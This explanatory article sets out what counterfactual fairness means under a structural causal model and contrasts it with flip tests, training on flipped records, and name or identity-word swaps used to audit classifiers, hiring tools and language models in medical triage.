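# Counterfactual fairness with and without an explicit causal model

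## What counterfactual fairness asks and what a causal model supplies

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for predictions about people, such as a credit score or a forecast of an applicant's grades. A prediction meets it if the prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. A sensitive attribute defines the groups; this is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that should not affect the prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for machine learning, where programs learn to predict outcomes from past records. Those records often reflect earlier discrimination, and a program that fits them closely will repeat it.

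The criterion is hard to apply because a lender has only a person's actual record and needs the one they would have had if born into another group. That person might have gone to a different school, lived in a different neighbourhood and earned different marks. This raises the question of whether the lender can construct the other record without knowing how group membership affects everything else in it.

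Some methods start from a diagram of causes and a set of equations. Others use no diagram and instead change the entry for race or sex while leaving the rest alone, equalise predictions between groups, or train a neural network to remove information about the group. Both kinds are called counterfactual fairness, so it helps to explain the concepts behind the term and then define it exactly.

### Graphs, equations and background variables

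The definition relies on the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Such a model has observed variables, like a person's sex, school and test score, and background variables, which are unobserved factors that no observed variable causes. A function called a structural equation determines each observed variable from its direct causes and its background variables. A probability distribution over the background variables completes the model. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) interpret a setting of the background variables as a particular unit, such as one patient or one student. Given those values, the equations determine every observed variable for that person.

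The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, and following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point. Any variable that can be reached from the sensitive attribute along the arrows is a descendant of it. The graph shows which variables enter each equation but not the equation's form. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley. In their graph, arrows run from gender to choice of department, from department to the admission decision, and from gender directly to the decision. The graph shows that gender could affect admission by two routes, but not how much either one contributes.

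An intervention replaces one of the equations with a constant. For example, do(A = 1) replaces the equation that determines A with A = 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Assigning a drug by coin toss is similar, because it removes the link between the treatment and the patient's circumstances. Selecting the people in a dataset who have A = 1 is a different operation, because it keeps the link between A and its causes.

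A small model will serve as the running example. A university uses a test score

X = 60 + 10A + U,

where A is the group, 0 or 1, and U is background noise that is independent of A and symmetric around zero. Both A and U have arrows into X. The 10 is a claim about a mechanism: membership of group 1 raises a person's score by ten points, perhaps because group 1 has better-funded schools. A regression of scores on group could return the same number without supporting that reading.

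### One applicant's score in the other group

Take an applicant in group 0 who scored 65. Kusner and colleagues, following Pearl, compute a counterfactual in three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the actual record. Here 65 = 60 + 0 + U, so U = 5.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the new value, A = 1.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same background. The score becomes 60 + 10 + 5 = 75.

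The answer is 75, although the average score in group 1 is 70. The applicant was five points above the average of group 0 and would be five points above the average of group 1, because holding U fixed keeps this applicant the same person in both worlds.

U often can't be determined exactly from the records. Suppose the university sees only whether an applicant reached 65. An applicant in group 1 who passed must have a U of at least −5, but the same applicant would have needed a U of at least 5 to pass in group 0. If U is distributed symmetrically around zero and a quarter of people have a U of at least 5, then three quarters have a U of at least −5, and the chance that this applicant would have passed in group 0 is one in three. Abduction now gives a distribution over U rather than a single value, so the counterfactual is a probability.

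### The definition, and two simpler criteria

Write Ŷ for the prediction, and Ŷ(a, U) for the prediction that a person with background U would get with A set to a. The notation comes from Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a follow-up by the same four researchers. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, every group a, every alternative group a′ and every possible prediction y,

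P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Counterfactual fairness requires that, for a person with record x in group a, the distribution of predictions with the group left at a match the distribution with the group changed to a′. Both distributions condition on the person's actual record and group, and use what these reveal about the person's background, so the comparison is between two versions of the same person.

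If the university predicts success by the raw score, Ŷ = X, the applicant gets 65 in the actual world and 75 in the counterfactual one, so the predictor fails. The adjusted score Ŷ = X − 10A gives 65 in both worlds and passes. It passes because it subtracts the effect of the applicant's group, which requires using the group as an input.

Some will object that the adjusted score gives different predictions to people with identical test results, since an applicant from group 1 who also scored 65 receives 55. The criterion permits this because the two applicants have different backgrounds, U = 5 and U = −5. Kusner and colleagues similarly use the equation X = A + U to show that comparing people who share a score but differ in group will show an apparent effect of A even when the predictor is counterfactually fair, because the comparison is between different people. This defence depends on the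 equation being correct. If the true advantage of group 1 were four points, the adjustment would subtract six points too many from every group 1 member's score.

Accuracy plays no part in the definition. A predictor that returns 50 for everyone is counterfactually fair and useless.

Paraphrases of the criterion often misstate what is held constant. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only the things that do not causally depend on A. Loftus and colleagues use the phrase "other things being equal", but they mean the background variables. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) instead hold all other attributes constant. Read literally, that keeps the applicant's score at 65 while the group changes. This is a flip test, which changes the recorded sensitive attribute, leaves every other input as it is, and checks whether the output changes.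 The raw-score predictor passes a flip test because it doesn't use A.

More careful accounts distinguish changing the gender entry in a person's record from working out what the record would have been if the person's gender had been different. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a 27-year-old man with a 60 per cent chance of getting a loan. Gender influences other features of his record, directly and indirectly, so a copy with only the gender entry changed does not describe the woman he would have been.

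Two criteria that need no causal model make a useful contrast. Fairness through unawareness requires only that the sensitive attribute stay out of the inputs. The raw score satisfies it and passes on the ten-point advantage all the same. Demographic parity requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1) for every y.

The raw score violates this, with averages of 60 and 70, but the adjusted score satisfies it. An auditor can check demographic parity from predictions and group labels, and unawareness from the list of inputs, without considering any counterfactuals.

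### Three levels of question

Pearl's classification of questions explains why that difference matters. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) distinguishes three levels, with association lowest, then intervention, then counterfactuals. Association is about what seeing x tells us about y, written P(y | x). Intervention is about what happens to y if we set x, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactuals are about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. Pearl's example is the probability that Joe would earn a certain salary had he finished college, given his actual salary and two years of college. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

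| Level | Question in the running example | Answer | Fairness criterion at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What do members of group 1 score on average? | 70 | Demographic parity |
| Intervention | What would the average be if everyone were in group 1? | 70 | Equal predictions under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) |
| Counterfactual | What would the applicant with A = 0 and X = 65 have scored in group 1? | 75 | Counterfactual fairness |

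*The Fairness Field Guide* has a longer table that classifies these criteria by the same levels. Unawareness has no row because it restricts a program's inputs rather than any distribution of outcomes.

Association and intervention agree at 70 only because nothing in the model affects both group and score. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example where all three levels differ. In their invented population, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and the symptom that usually prompts doctors to prescribe a drug appears only in resistant patients. Of those who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not. Yet if doctors gave it to everyone, 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40 per cent would. The treated patients did well because so many of them were resistant. Of the patients who went without the drug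 and died, about 2 per cent would have lived had they taken it. That last figure has to be calculated from the model's equations, because no experiment can directly measure how patients who died untreated would have fared with the drug.

The step from intervention to counterfactual matters most for fairness, and Loftus and colleagues show why with a contrived predictor. Each person has a background value U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. People with U = 1 receive a prediction equal to their group, A, and people with U = 0 receive the opposite, 1 − A. Half of all people would receive the favourable prediction whether everyone were placed in group 1 or in group 0, so the predictor satisfies the interventional criterion exactly. Yet a change of group would reverse every person's prediction.

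Kusner and colleagues conclude that society should not settle for guarantees about averages. Loftus and colleagues concede that there is a case against this view. A randomised trial could in principle estimate an average effect, but a counterfactual criterion depends on the joint behaviour of two outcomes that no one can ever observe together. One can also reasonably doubt whether there is any fact about the outcome that did not happen. Anyone who wants a guarantee for individuals has to assume that there is such a fact and make assumptions about how the two outcomes are related.

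More data will not remove the need for causal assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level of the causal hierarchy is not enough to answer every question at the levels above it. A method that derives counterfactuals from observed records therefore relies on causal assumptions, whether or not its designers stated them.

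### No graph, a graph alone, and a graph with equations

Arguments over whether counterfactual fairness "needs a causal model" tend to conflate three levels of knowledge: no causal graph, a causal graph, and a full set of structural equations. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), a survey, divides methods into causal-graph-aware ones, which take a whole or partial causal graph as input, and causal-graph-unaware ones, which do not. (The graphs in its title are networks of records, such as friendships between users, not causal graphs.) According to a table in the survey, a statistical model supports predictions under unchanged conditions, a causal graphical model also supports interventions, and only structural equations make counterfactuals available. A graph-aware method may therefore still lack the information needed to compute a counterfactual.

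Without a causal graph, the university has a file of scores and group labels, from which it can calculate the group averages of 60 and 70. Unawareness and flip tests, including those that swap names or identity words in a text, work without a graph. So do methods that match the distributions of groups, and many that learn a representation of each person from which the group is hard to recover. One method in the survey, NIFTY, flips the sensitive attribute in each record of a network and trains a neural network to represent the original and flipped versions similarly.

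Methods that leave out the graph still make causal assumptions. As the survey points out, a flipped record is a true counterfactual only if the sensitive attribute has no effect on the other attributes or on the links between records, which is rarely true. The potential-outcomes framework in statistics also estimates causal effects without a graph. It commonly relies on ignorability, the assumption that group membership is independent of the values people would have under each group, as if groups were assigned at random.

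With a graph alone, the university knows that A affects X and that nothing else affects both, so the ten-point gap between the averages is the average effect of the group. But the graph doesn't determine what the applicant with 65 would have scored in the other group, because several sets of equations fit the same graph and the same data. This counterfactual is therefore not identified. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) defines a quantity as unidentifiable if two models can share a graph and agree on all the observed distributions but give the quantity different values. According to *Fair Enough?* (2023), some measures of discrimination against individuals have this problem, and computing them requires structural equations, which add assumptions beyond those in the graph.

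A graph can still be enough to guarantee a fair prediction. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. Changing A affects only A and its descendants, so non-descendants have the same values in the actual and counterfactual worlds, and any function of them does too. The guarantee requires knowing only which variables are downstream of A, not the equations or the rest of the graph. It can therefore require far less causal knowledge than computing what a person's record would have been.

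The rule discards information. In the running example, the only input is a descendant of A, so the university must make the same prediction for everyone. Kusner and colleagues expect that in many problems few, if any, observed variables will be unaffected by a demographic attribute.

Several families of methods work at this middle level. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) selects usable features when the data and some background knowledge determine only part of the graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) starts from a graph over clusters of variables, which is easier to estimate than one over single variables. It targets interventional fairness, so its guarantee is one level below counterfactual fairness. Loftus and colleagues also describe a line of work that turns the causal effects one wants to remove into constraints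 on the observed data, using a graph and some independence assumptions but no explicit equations. This approach discards information from any descendant of A that lies on a path its users judge unfair, and it fails altogether when the data and graph do not identify the effect.

The university needs a graph and equations to arrive at 75. Kusner and colleagues describe two ways to build such a model. One is to postulate a hidden cause, such as an applicant's knowledge, and to model the observed scores as uncertain consequences of it. The other, which makes stronger assumptions, is to write deterministic equations with additive error terms, as in X = 60 + 10A + U, and to give the recovered errors to the predictor. The predictor can then use the part of the score that does not come from the group, which a rule based on non-descendants would discard. They advise treating the untestable parts of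 such a model as conjectures, open to revision when someone measures a previously hidden variable.

Some methods fall between the last two levels of knowledge. GEAR, which *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* lists as graph-aware, starts with an explicit causal graph for each person and their neighbours in a network. It then trains a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, to generate the features and links that would follow from a changed sensitive attribute, instead of using equations written by hand. The form of the equations therefore depends on the autoencoder's design and on what it learns from the data.

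## Changing only the sensitive attribute in a data record

A flip test compares a program's output for a person's record with its output for a copy that differs only in the sensitive attribute, so anyone who can run the program can do the test.

### How the flip test works

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool that makes this comparison. In one example, a bank's program reads an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested loan, then answers yes or no. Themis takes four steps to test whether race affects the answer.

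1. Generate a random application from a description of the valid inputs, and run the program on it.
2. Copy the application, change the race to each alternative value, leave every other field alone, and run the program on the copies.
3. Count the application if any copy gets a different answer.
4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough. If Themis has counted a proportion p of r applications, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96√(p(1 − p)/r).

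The score is the share of inputs whose output changes when only the sensitive attribute changes. The tester doesn't need to know who deserves a loan, because the test only compares the program's outputs with each other.

This score can detect differences that don't show up in group averages. Suppose the bank approves 30 per cent of applicants of one race at random, but for the other race approves the 30 per cent with the most savings. The approval rates match, although the program applies different rules to the two groups. Galhotra and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran Themis on 20 programs trained on census or credit data, 12 of them built with methods meant to prevent discrimination. One decision tree designed to avoid gender discrimination gave favourable outputs to men and women at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart, but changing the gender entry changed the output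 for 11.27 per cent of inputs.

Galhotra and colleagues call their measure a causal discrimination score. Changing only the race field is a causal experiment on the software, so it shows how that field affects the software's answer, but not how race affected the applicant's income before the applicant filled in the form.

Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the flip score can miss disparities between groups. If older people have higher incomes and larger savings, a program that considers only income and savings will approve more of them without using their age, so its flip score for age is zero. Comparing group averages can also miss the disparity if the comparison uses Themis's random applications. Themis generates age and savings independently, so its older applicants are no richer than its younger ones. Galhotra and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring disparities on a realistic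 population.

### Passing the test is the same as unawareness

A predictor f(X, A) takes the sensitive attribute A and all the other inputs X. If it passes the flip test on every possible input, then f(x, 0) = f(x, 1) for every x, so the predictor is a function of X alone. Conversely, a function of X alone always passes, because changing only A can't change its output.

The flip test therefore enforces only fairness through unawareness, except that it allows a program to read A without using it, which a strict interpretation of unawareness would forbid. Neither criterion prevents a predictor from using near-copies of A. If a form records both sex and a title such as Mr or Ms, a predictor that relies on the title will pass the test when only the sex field is flipped.

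A failure can also be hard to interpret because, as Galhotra and colleagues note, changing one characteristic and leaving the correlated ones alone may create unrealistic inputs. For example, lowering the age on a record can produce a 15-year-old with a doctorate. A model has not been trained on such people, so its output for them may be weak evidence of how it treats actual applicants.

### Two predictors with opposite verdicts

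The flip test can depart from counterfactual fairness when applied to the university's test score, X = 60 + 10A + U. For an applicant in group 0 who scored 65, the flip changes the group to 1 but leaves the score at 65. Under this equation, the score would rise to 75.

| Predictor | Actual record | Flipped record | Counterfactual record | Flip test | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
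| X | 65 | 65 | 75 | Passes | Fails |
| X − 10A | 65 | 55 | 65 | Fails | Passes |

The flip test gives the wrong result for both scores if it is used to check counterfactual fairness. The raw score passes because the flip doesn't add the ten-point advantage to the new record. The adjusted score fails because the flip triggers the ten-point deduction without adding the ten points the deduction is meant to remove.

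The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the university admits anyone whose prediction is at least 65, and a tester draws scores evenly between 0 and 100. Under the adjusted score, flipping the sensitive attribute changes the decision for everyone who scored from 65 up to 75, so the fair rule gets a discrimination score of 10 per cent, while the unfair rule, which uses the raw score, gets zero.

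Galhotra and colleagues argue that counterfactual fairness can miss discrimination when a program favours some members of a group and penalises other, similar members. They describe the criterion as comparing populations that differ only in the sensitive attribute. However, the definition by Kusner and colleagues conditions on one person's record. If a program always gives the same output for the same record, that person's actual prediction is certain. The definition then requires the counterfactual prediction to equal it with certainty, so favourable and unfavourable changes cannot offset each other.

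### The red car: how leaving out race can introduce unfairness

A predictor that ignores A can be less fair than one that uses it. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race are more likely to drive red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer charges extra for red cars, it will overcharge members of that race for a preference unrelated to their driving.

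Let A be race, U aggressiveness, X the preference for red cars and Y the accident rate. Kusner and colleagues use the linear equations

X = αA + βU and Y = γU,

with none of the coefficients equal to zero. If the insurer fits a least-squares regression of Y on X alone, the slope is

λ = βγ Var(U) / (α² Var(A) + β² Var(U)).

Changing a driver's race from 0 to 1 changes X by α, so it changes the prediction by λα. If the insurer includes race in the regression, the fitted prediction becomes

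(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU,

which is the same whatever the driver's race. A red car is evidence of aggression, but weaker evidence for drivers whose group prefers red cars anyway. The insurer can make that allowance only if it knows the driver's race.

The university's score has the same structure. Suppose later success is Y = U, half of the applicants belong to each group, and U has a variance of 100. The regression on the score alone has a slope of 0.8. It predicts 0 for the applicant who scored 65, and would predict 8 for the same applicant in group 1. The regression that includes the group predicts X − 60 − 10A. This gives 5 in both worlds, which is the correct answer.

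Adding A does not always help. Kusner and colleagues give a second case, in which gender affects students' academic records and discrimination also affects their success after graduation. Suppose discrimination adds five points to the later success of group 1, so that Y = U + 5A. The regression on X and A now predicts X − 60 − 5A, which gives the applicant 5 in the actual world and 10 in the counterfactual one. The regression is accurate, but the outcome it predicts is itself unfair. Kusner and colleagues show that the method also fails when X affects Y directly, for example when heavier policing of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests there.

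Both regressions give A a non-zero coefficient, so both fail the flip test, although only the first is counterfactually fair. Telling them apart requires knowing whether A affects the outcome.

### Training on flipped copies

Some developers flip the sensitive attribute to train a model as well as to test it. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, describe the basic method, which adds a copy of every training record with the opposite sensitive attribute but the same features and outcome. In the doubled dataset, each combination of features and outcome appears equally often in both groups, so the sensitive attribute carries no information about the features or the outcome.

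A therefore does not help predict Y in the doubled data, and a model fitted to that data comes close to the one the developer would get by deleting the column. For the university, with Y = U, a least-squares regression on the doubled data gives A a coefficient of zero and the score a slope of 0.8. Adding the flipped copies has turned the counterfactually fair regression into the unfair one and created an eight-point gap between the groups' average predictions, which were equal before.

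The gap may shrink in other datasets. Maughan and colleagues trained neural networks to predict income from census data and reoffending from criminal records. The networks trained with flipped copies of the records did much better on common measures of group fairness, as one would expect if the original networks had been using race or sex directly to the disadvantage of one group. This improvement doesn't establish counterfactual fairness. As Maughan and colleagues explain, the census data include job category, which probably correlates with gender, and flipping the sensitive attribute leaves job category unchanged, so a network can still discriminate through it.

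That limitation also affects the paper's main experiment, which tested a tool for detecting unfair predictions and used the network trained on flipped copies as its example of a fair network. The paper concedes that where the tool and the network disagreed, the network may have been wrong.

*FairGen* (2022) describes a variant of the recipe that adds only the most realistic copies. It groups the real records into clusters for each combination of group and outcome, then ranks the copies by their distance from the cluster centres. This excludes some of the strangest copies. However, the remaining copies still have their original features, so even a more plausible copy may not be the record that the person would have had with a different sensitive attribute.

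### When a flip is enough

The flip test and counterfactual fairness give the same result when the sensitive attribute A does not causally affect any other input to the predictor, because changing a person's group would then change only A among the inputs.

One of the synthetic datasets that Maughan and colleagues built meets this condition by design. They generated the features and outcomes first and then assigned gender at random, so gender could not have affected anything else. With real records, whether race affects income, schooling or job category is a causal question. A tester who relies on flipping race alone assumes that it doesn't, perhaps without noticing.

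Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, reject simple flips for this reason, despite the name of their method. In their hiring example, gender correlates with hair length and work experience, and a model can use either as a substitute for gender. They add a practical objection: the model in their example doesn't take gender as an input, so there is nothing to flip. (In free text, which has no such field, testers swap names or identity words instead.)

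The flip test does detect direct use of the sensitive attribute. This is useful when an auditor can run a program but can't inspect its code, and it catches cases like the decision tree above, where group averages look almost equal. The auditor still has to find out why the program uses the attribute. The adjusted score uses it to remove an advantage, but the flip test would give the same result for a program whose designer deducted ten points from group 1 out of prejudice.

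### A hiring system with no race field to flip

A system that would pass a flip test can still produce large disparities between groups. At the hiring company pymetrics, for example, job applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model then compares their play with that of an employer's current staff to determine whether to recommend them.

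Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined pymetrics' source code in the summer of 2020 for *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). They confirmed that the models did not take demographic data as inputs and that the training data contained no overt proxies such as postcodes. The company used race and gender only to check finished models. These findings call for some caution because pymetrics paid for the audit, four of the eight authors worked there, and the audit covered its standard product rather than versions customised for clients. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), whose authors had independent control of their analysis, also describes models that score applicants on gameplay features.

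Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Only 40.2 per cent of applicants had reported their race, so most records had no race entry to change. Changing the entry in the other records could not affect the recommendation, because the models never received it, so every model would get a flip score of zero for race.

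The researchers tested for disparities using the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which flags a position if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most selected group's rate. They also required the difference to be statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.62 per cent. Those positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward.

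Pooling all positions hides this. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, which is within the four-fifths limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains that a tool might often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, and that the two patterns would cancel out in the average.

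The summary also says that the system "discriminated" against these applicants, which is more than the measurements show. A gap between groups does not show how any one applicant would have played the games, or which jobs they would have applied for, if they had been of another race. According to Wilson and colleagues, before releasing a standard model, pymetrics required it to satisfy the four-fifths rule on a test population with equal numbers from each racial group. The later gaps may therefore partly reflect who applied for each job, as well as any effect of race on how people play. Separating the two would require assumptions about how race affects both.

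## Swapping names and identity words in text and prompts

Comments, résumés and medical notes often have no separate field for race or sex, so an auditor running a flip test has to edit the text itself. The usual edit replaces a name, a pronoun or an identity word such as "gay" and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers also widely use this method to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

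### A fairness criterion for text

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, based a formal criterion on this edit. They studied programs that estimate how likely an online comment is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. One program gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 per cent chance. Words like "gay" appear relatively often in the toxic comments that such programs learn from.

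Let f(x) be the predicted probability for a text x. Let Φ(x) be the set of texts that result from swapping identity words in x for others on a fixed list. A program satisfies counterfactual token fairness if, for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x),

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. A text that contains no word on the list has no swapped versions, so it passes automatically.

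Garg and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and compared three remedies.

- Blinding replaces every listed word with the same placeholder. The classifier can see that a comment mentions a group but not which one.
- Augmentation adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data, with their original labels.
- Logit pairing penalises differences between the outputs for a comment and its swapped copy. It adds λ|g(x) − g(x′)| to the training error, where g is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability and λ sets the size of the penalty.

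They then measured the average gap between the predictions for original and swapped versions of non-toxic comments from another forum.

| Remedy | Gap for words used in training | Gap for words held back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blinding | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

None of the remedies noticeably reduced overall accuracy, but the benefits were largely limited to words on the list. The blinded classifier gave "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are Muslim" a 61 per cent chance of being toxic. It gave "Some people are Christian" only 16 per cent, because "Christian" was one of the words deliberately left off the list.

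A classifier can treat two sentences equally and still be wrong about both. Blinding gave the "gay" and "straight" sentences the same toxicity score, 61 per cent, so the classifier now called two harmless sentences toxic. Logit pairing also gave them equal scores, but at 14 per cent.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Some swaps change a sentence's meaning in a way that matters for the task. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and recommend leaving them out of Φ(x).

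Asymmetric pairs are difficult to find. Garg and colleagues expected few of them among non-toxic comments, so they tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. The classifier still learned to treat the identity words as near-synonyms, and did so in toxic comments too. With the strongest version of the full penalty, the classifier missed 83 comments that the original classifier had judged correctly. One of the researchers labelled 27 of these as asymmetric.

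The same problem arises in medical audits, because some conditions occur in only one sex. In each case someone has to decide in advance which differences are legitimate, and the swap doesn't show which ones are.

### What a swap measures

Suppose the university asks a language model to rate written applications out of 100. One application has a first name common in group 0 and reports a test score of 65. An auditor replaces the name with one common in group 1, and the rating rises from 60 to 64. The four-point increase is the effect of changing the name on this model's rating of this application, with the rest of the text fixed.

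The reported score also stays at 65, although the same applicant would have scored 75 in group 1. A model that ignored names and repeated the score would therefore show no effect, just as the raw score passes a flip test.

The design of name-swapping tests comes from hiring audits, in which researchers send employers matched résumés under different names. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a well-known field experiment of this kind in 2004, using names such as Emily and Lakisha. Hiring audits also measure the response to a name, and they have the advantage of recording real employers' decisions. But a language model, unlike an employer, can process each version with no memory of the other, as often as the auditor likes.

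### Gender in emergency triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested how language models handle triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They built 9,346 pairs of short patient descriptions from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. The records contained no names, so the researchers added first names that matched each patient's recorded race and gender. The second description in each pair had a different gender and name but the same complaint, vital signs and medications. For example, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, became DeShawn, a 59-year-old man. They did not pair 22 descriptions of sex-linked conditions.

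Five models rated the urgency of every description on a five-level scale. Depending on the model, the two ratings differed in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs. For DeepSeek-V3.1 they differed in 12.0 per cent, with the woman rated less urgent in about 8 per cent of pairs and the man in about 4 per cent, a ratio of 2.15 to 1. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where the woman was rated less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

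Young and Matthews then changed the name and the gender separately. When they changed only the gender, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.57. When they replaced the name with another of the same gender and race, the rating changed in 9.9 per cent of cases, but almost equally in both directions. For Gemini 3 Flash, changing only the gender produced no imbalance, while changing both produced a ratio of 1.34. The Gemini comparison is less reliable because the separate tests used a different provider from the main experiment.

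They also tried a blinded condition, which removed the name, gender and age from both descriptions.

| Model | Ratings that differed after the swap | Ratings that differed after blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Blinding makes the two descriptions in a pair identical, so gender cannot explain the differences that remain. These differences are probably variation between runs, which for the last three models is large enough to account for the entire original rate. Young and Matthews conclude that their results reflect differences in the input, because Gemini changed only 2 of 499 ratings when they gave it the same descriptions twice. They didn't repeat that check for the other models.

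The direction of DeepSeek's changes is stronger evidence than their number. Random variation should disadvantage men and women equally often, so it can't easily explain a ratio of 2.15. When the descriptions were identical, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.00, as expected.

Young and Matthews also infer that age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias, because the ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and gender but kept the age. However, that figure compares each edited description with its original, which still stated the patient's gender. The figure of 1.00 compares two identical texts. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't isolate the effect of age.

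### Harmless rewording as a baseline

Language models can change their answers after almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each description, it changed 14.1 per cent. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the gender-swap result is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

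An auditor can't change gender in a text, for example by replacing "male" with "female", without also changing the words and their statistical patterns. The auditor could also signal the same gender through a pronoun or a title, and the model might respond differently to each. Causal inference usually assumes that all versions of a treatment have the same effect, which is called treatment variation irrelevance. Yang and colleagues argue that edits to prompts violate this assumption.

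Their correction compares each targeted edit with a harmless one of similar size.

1. Make the targeted edit to a prompt p, giving p′, and record what share of the text it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original prompt, changing a similar share, to give p″.
3. Measure how far each edit moves the model's probabilities for the possible answers. Call these distances d(p, p′) and d(p, p″).
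4. Calculate Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″) for every prompt, and test whether the average is greater than zero. Use a stricter threshold when running many such tests.

The edits being compared should be similar in size, because larger edits can flip more answers. For one medical question, paraphrases that changed 5 per cent of the text flipped 6 per cent of answers, while those that changed 60 per cent flipped 14 per cent. Comparing probabilities also makes the test more sensitive, because it detects a drop in the model's confidence from 95 to 85 per cent even if the answer stays the same.

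Yang and colleagues applied the correction to MedPerturb, a set of medical prompts whose creators had reported that models respond to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant. All five were for edits that made the language more colourful, tested on the smaller of two models, and none involved gender. Rerunning the unchanged prompt would have been too weak a baseline. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning the prompt, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was no larger than that of paraphrasing.

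The correction can still detect bias. Yang and colleagues asked models whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from a man to a woman consistently moved the answer towards "nurse", lowering the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. In one model, this change flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, so counting changed answers would have made the bias look negligible.

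A null result under this test is weaker evidence than it may seem. The MedPerturb analysis used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the baseline for comparison too high. Comparing only the sizes of the effects can also miss a difference in direction. If a paraphrase flips 12 per cent of answers at random and a gender swap flips 12 per cent mostly to women's disadvantage, the flip rates are equal. Yang and colleagues addressed this in the biography test by estimating the direction of the effect separately.

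The paraphrase result is troubling in itself, because a model that changes one answer in seven after a harmless rewording is unreliable. But this unreliability affects everyone, so it would be wrong to count the changed answers as gender bias.

### A placebo word

An alternative baseline is a placebo, a word with no demographic meaning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, used one in ComFair, a benchmark of about 479,000 test items. They added identity words to existing fairness questions rather than swapping them, so that "a man and a woman" might become "an Asian man and an Asian woman". For one type of task, in which models choose between given options, they also tried inserting the placebo "standing" in the same position.

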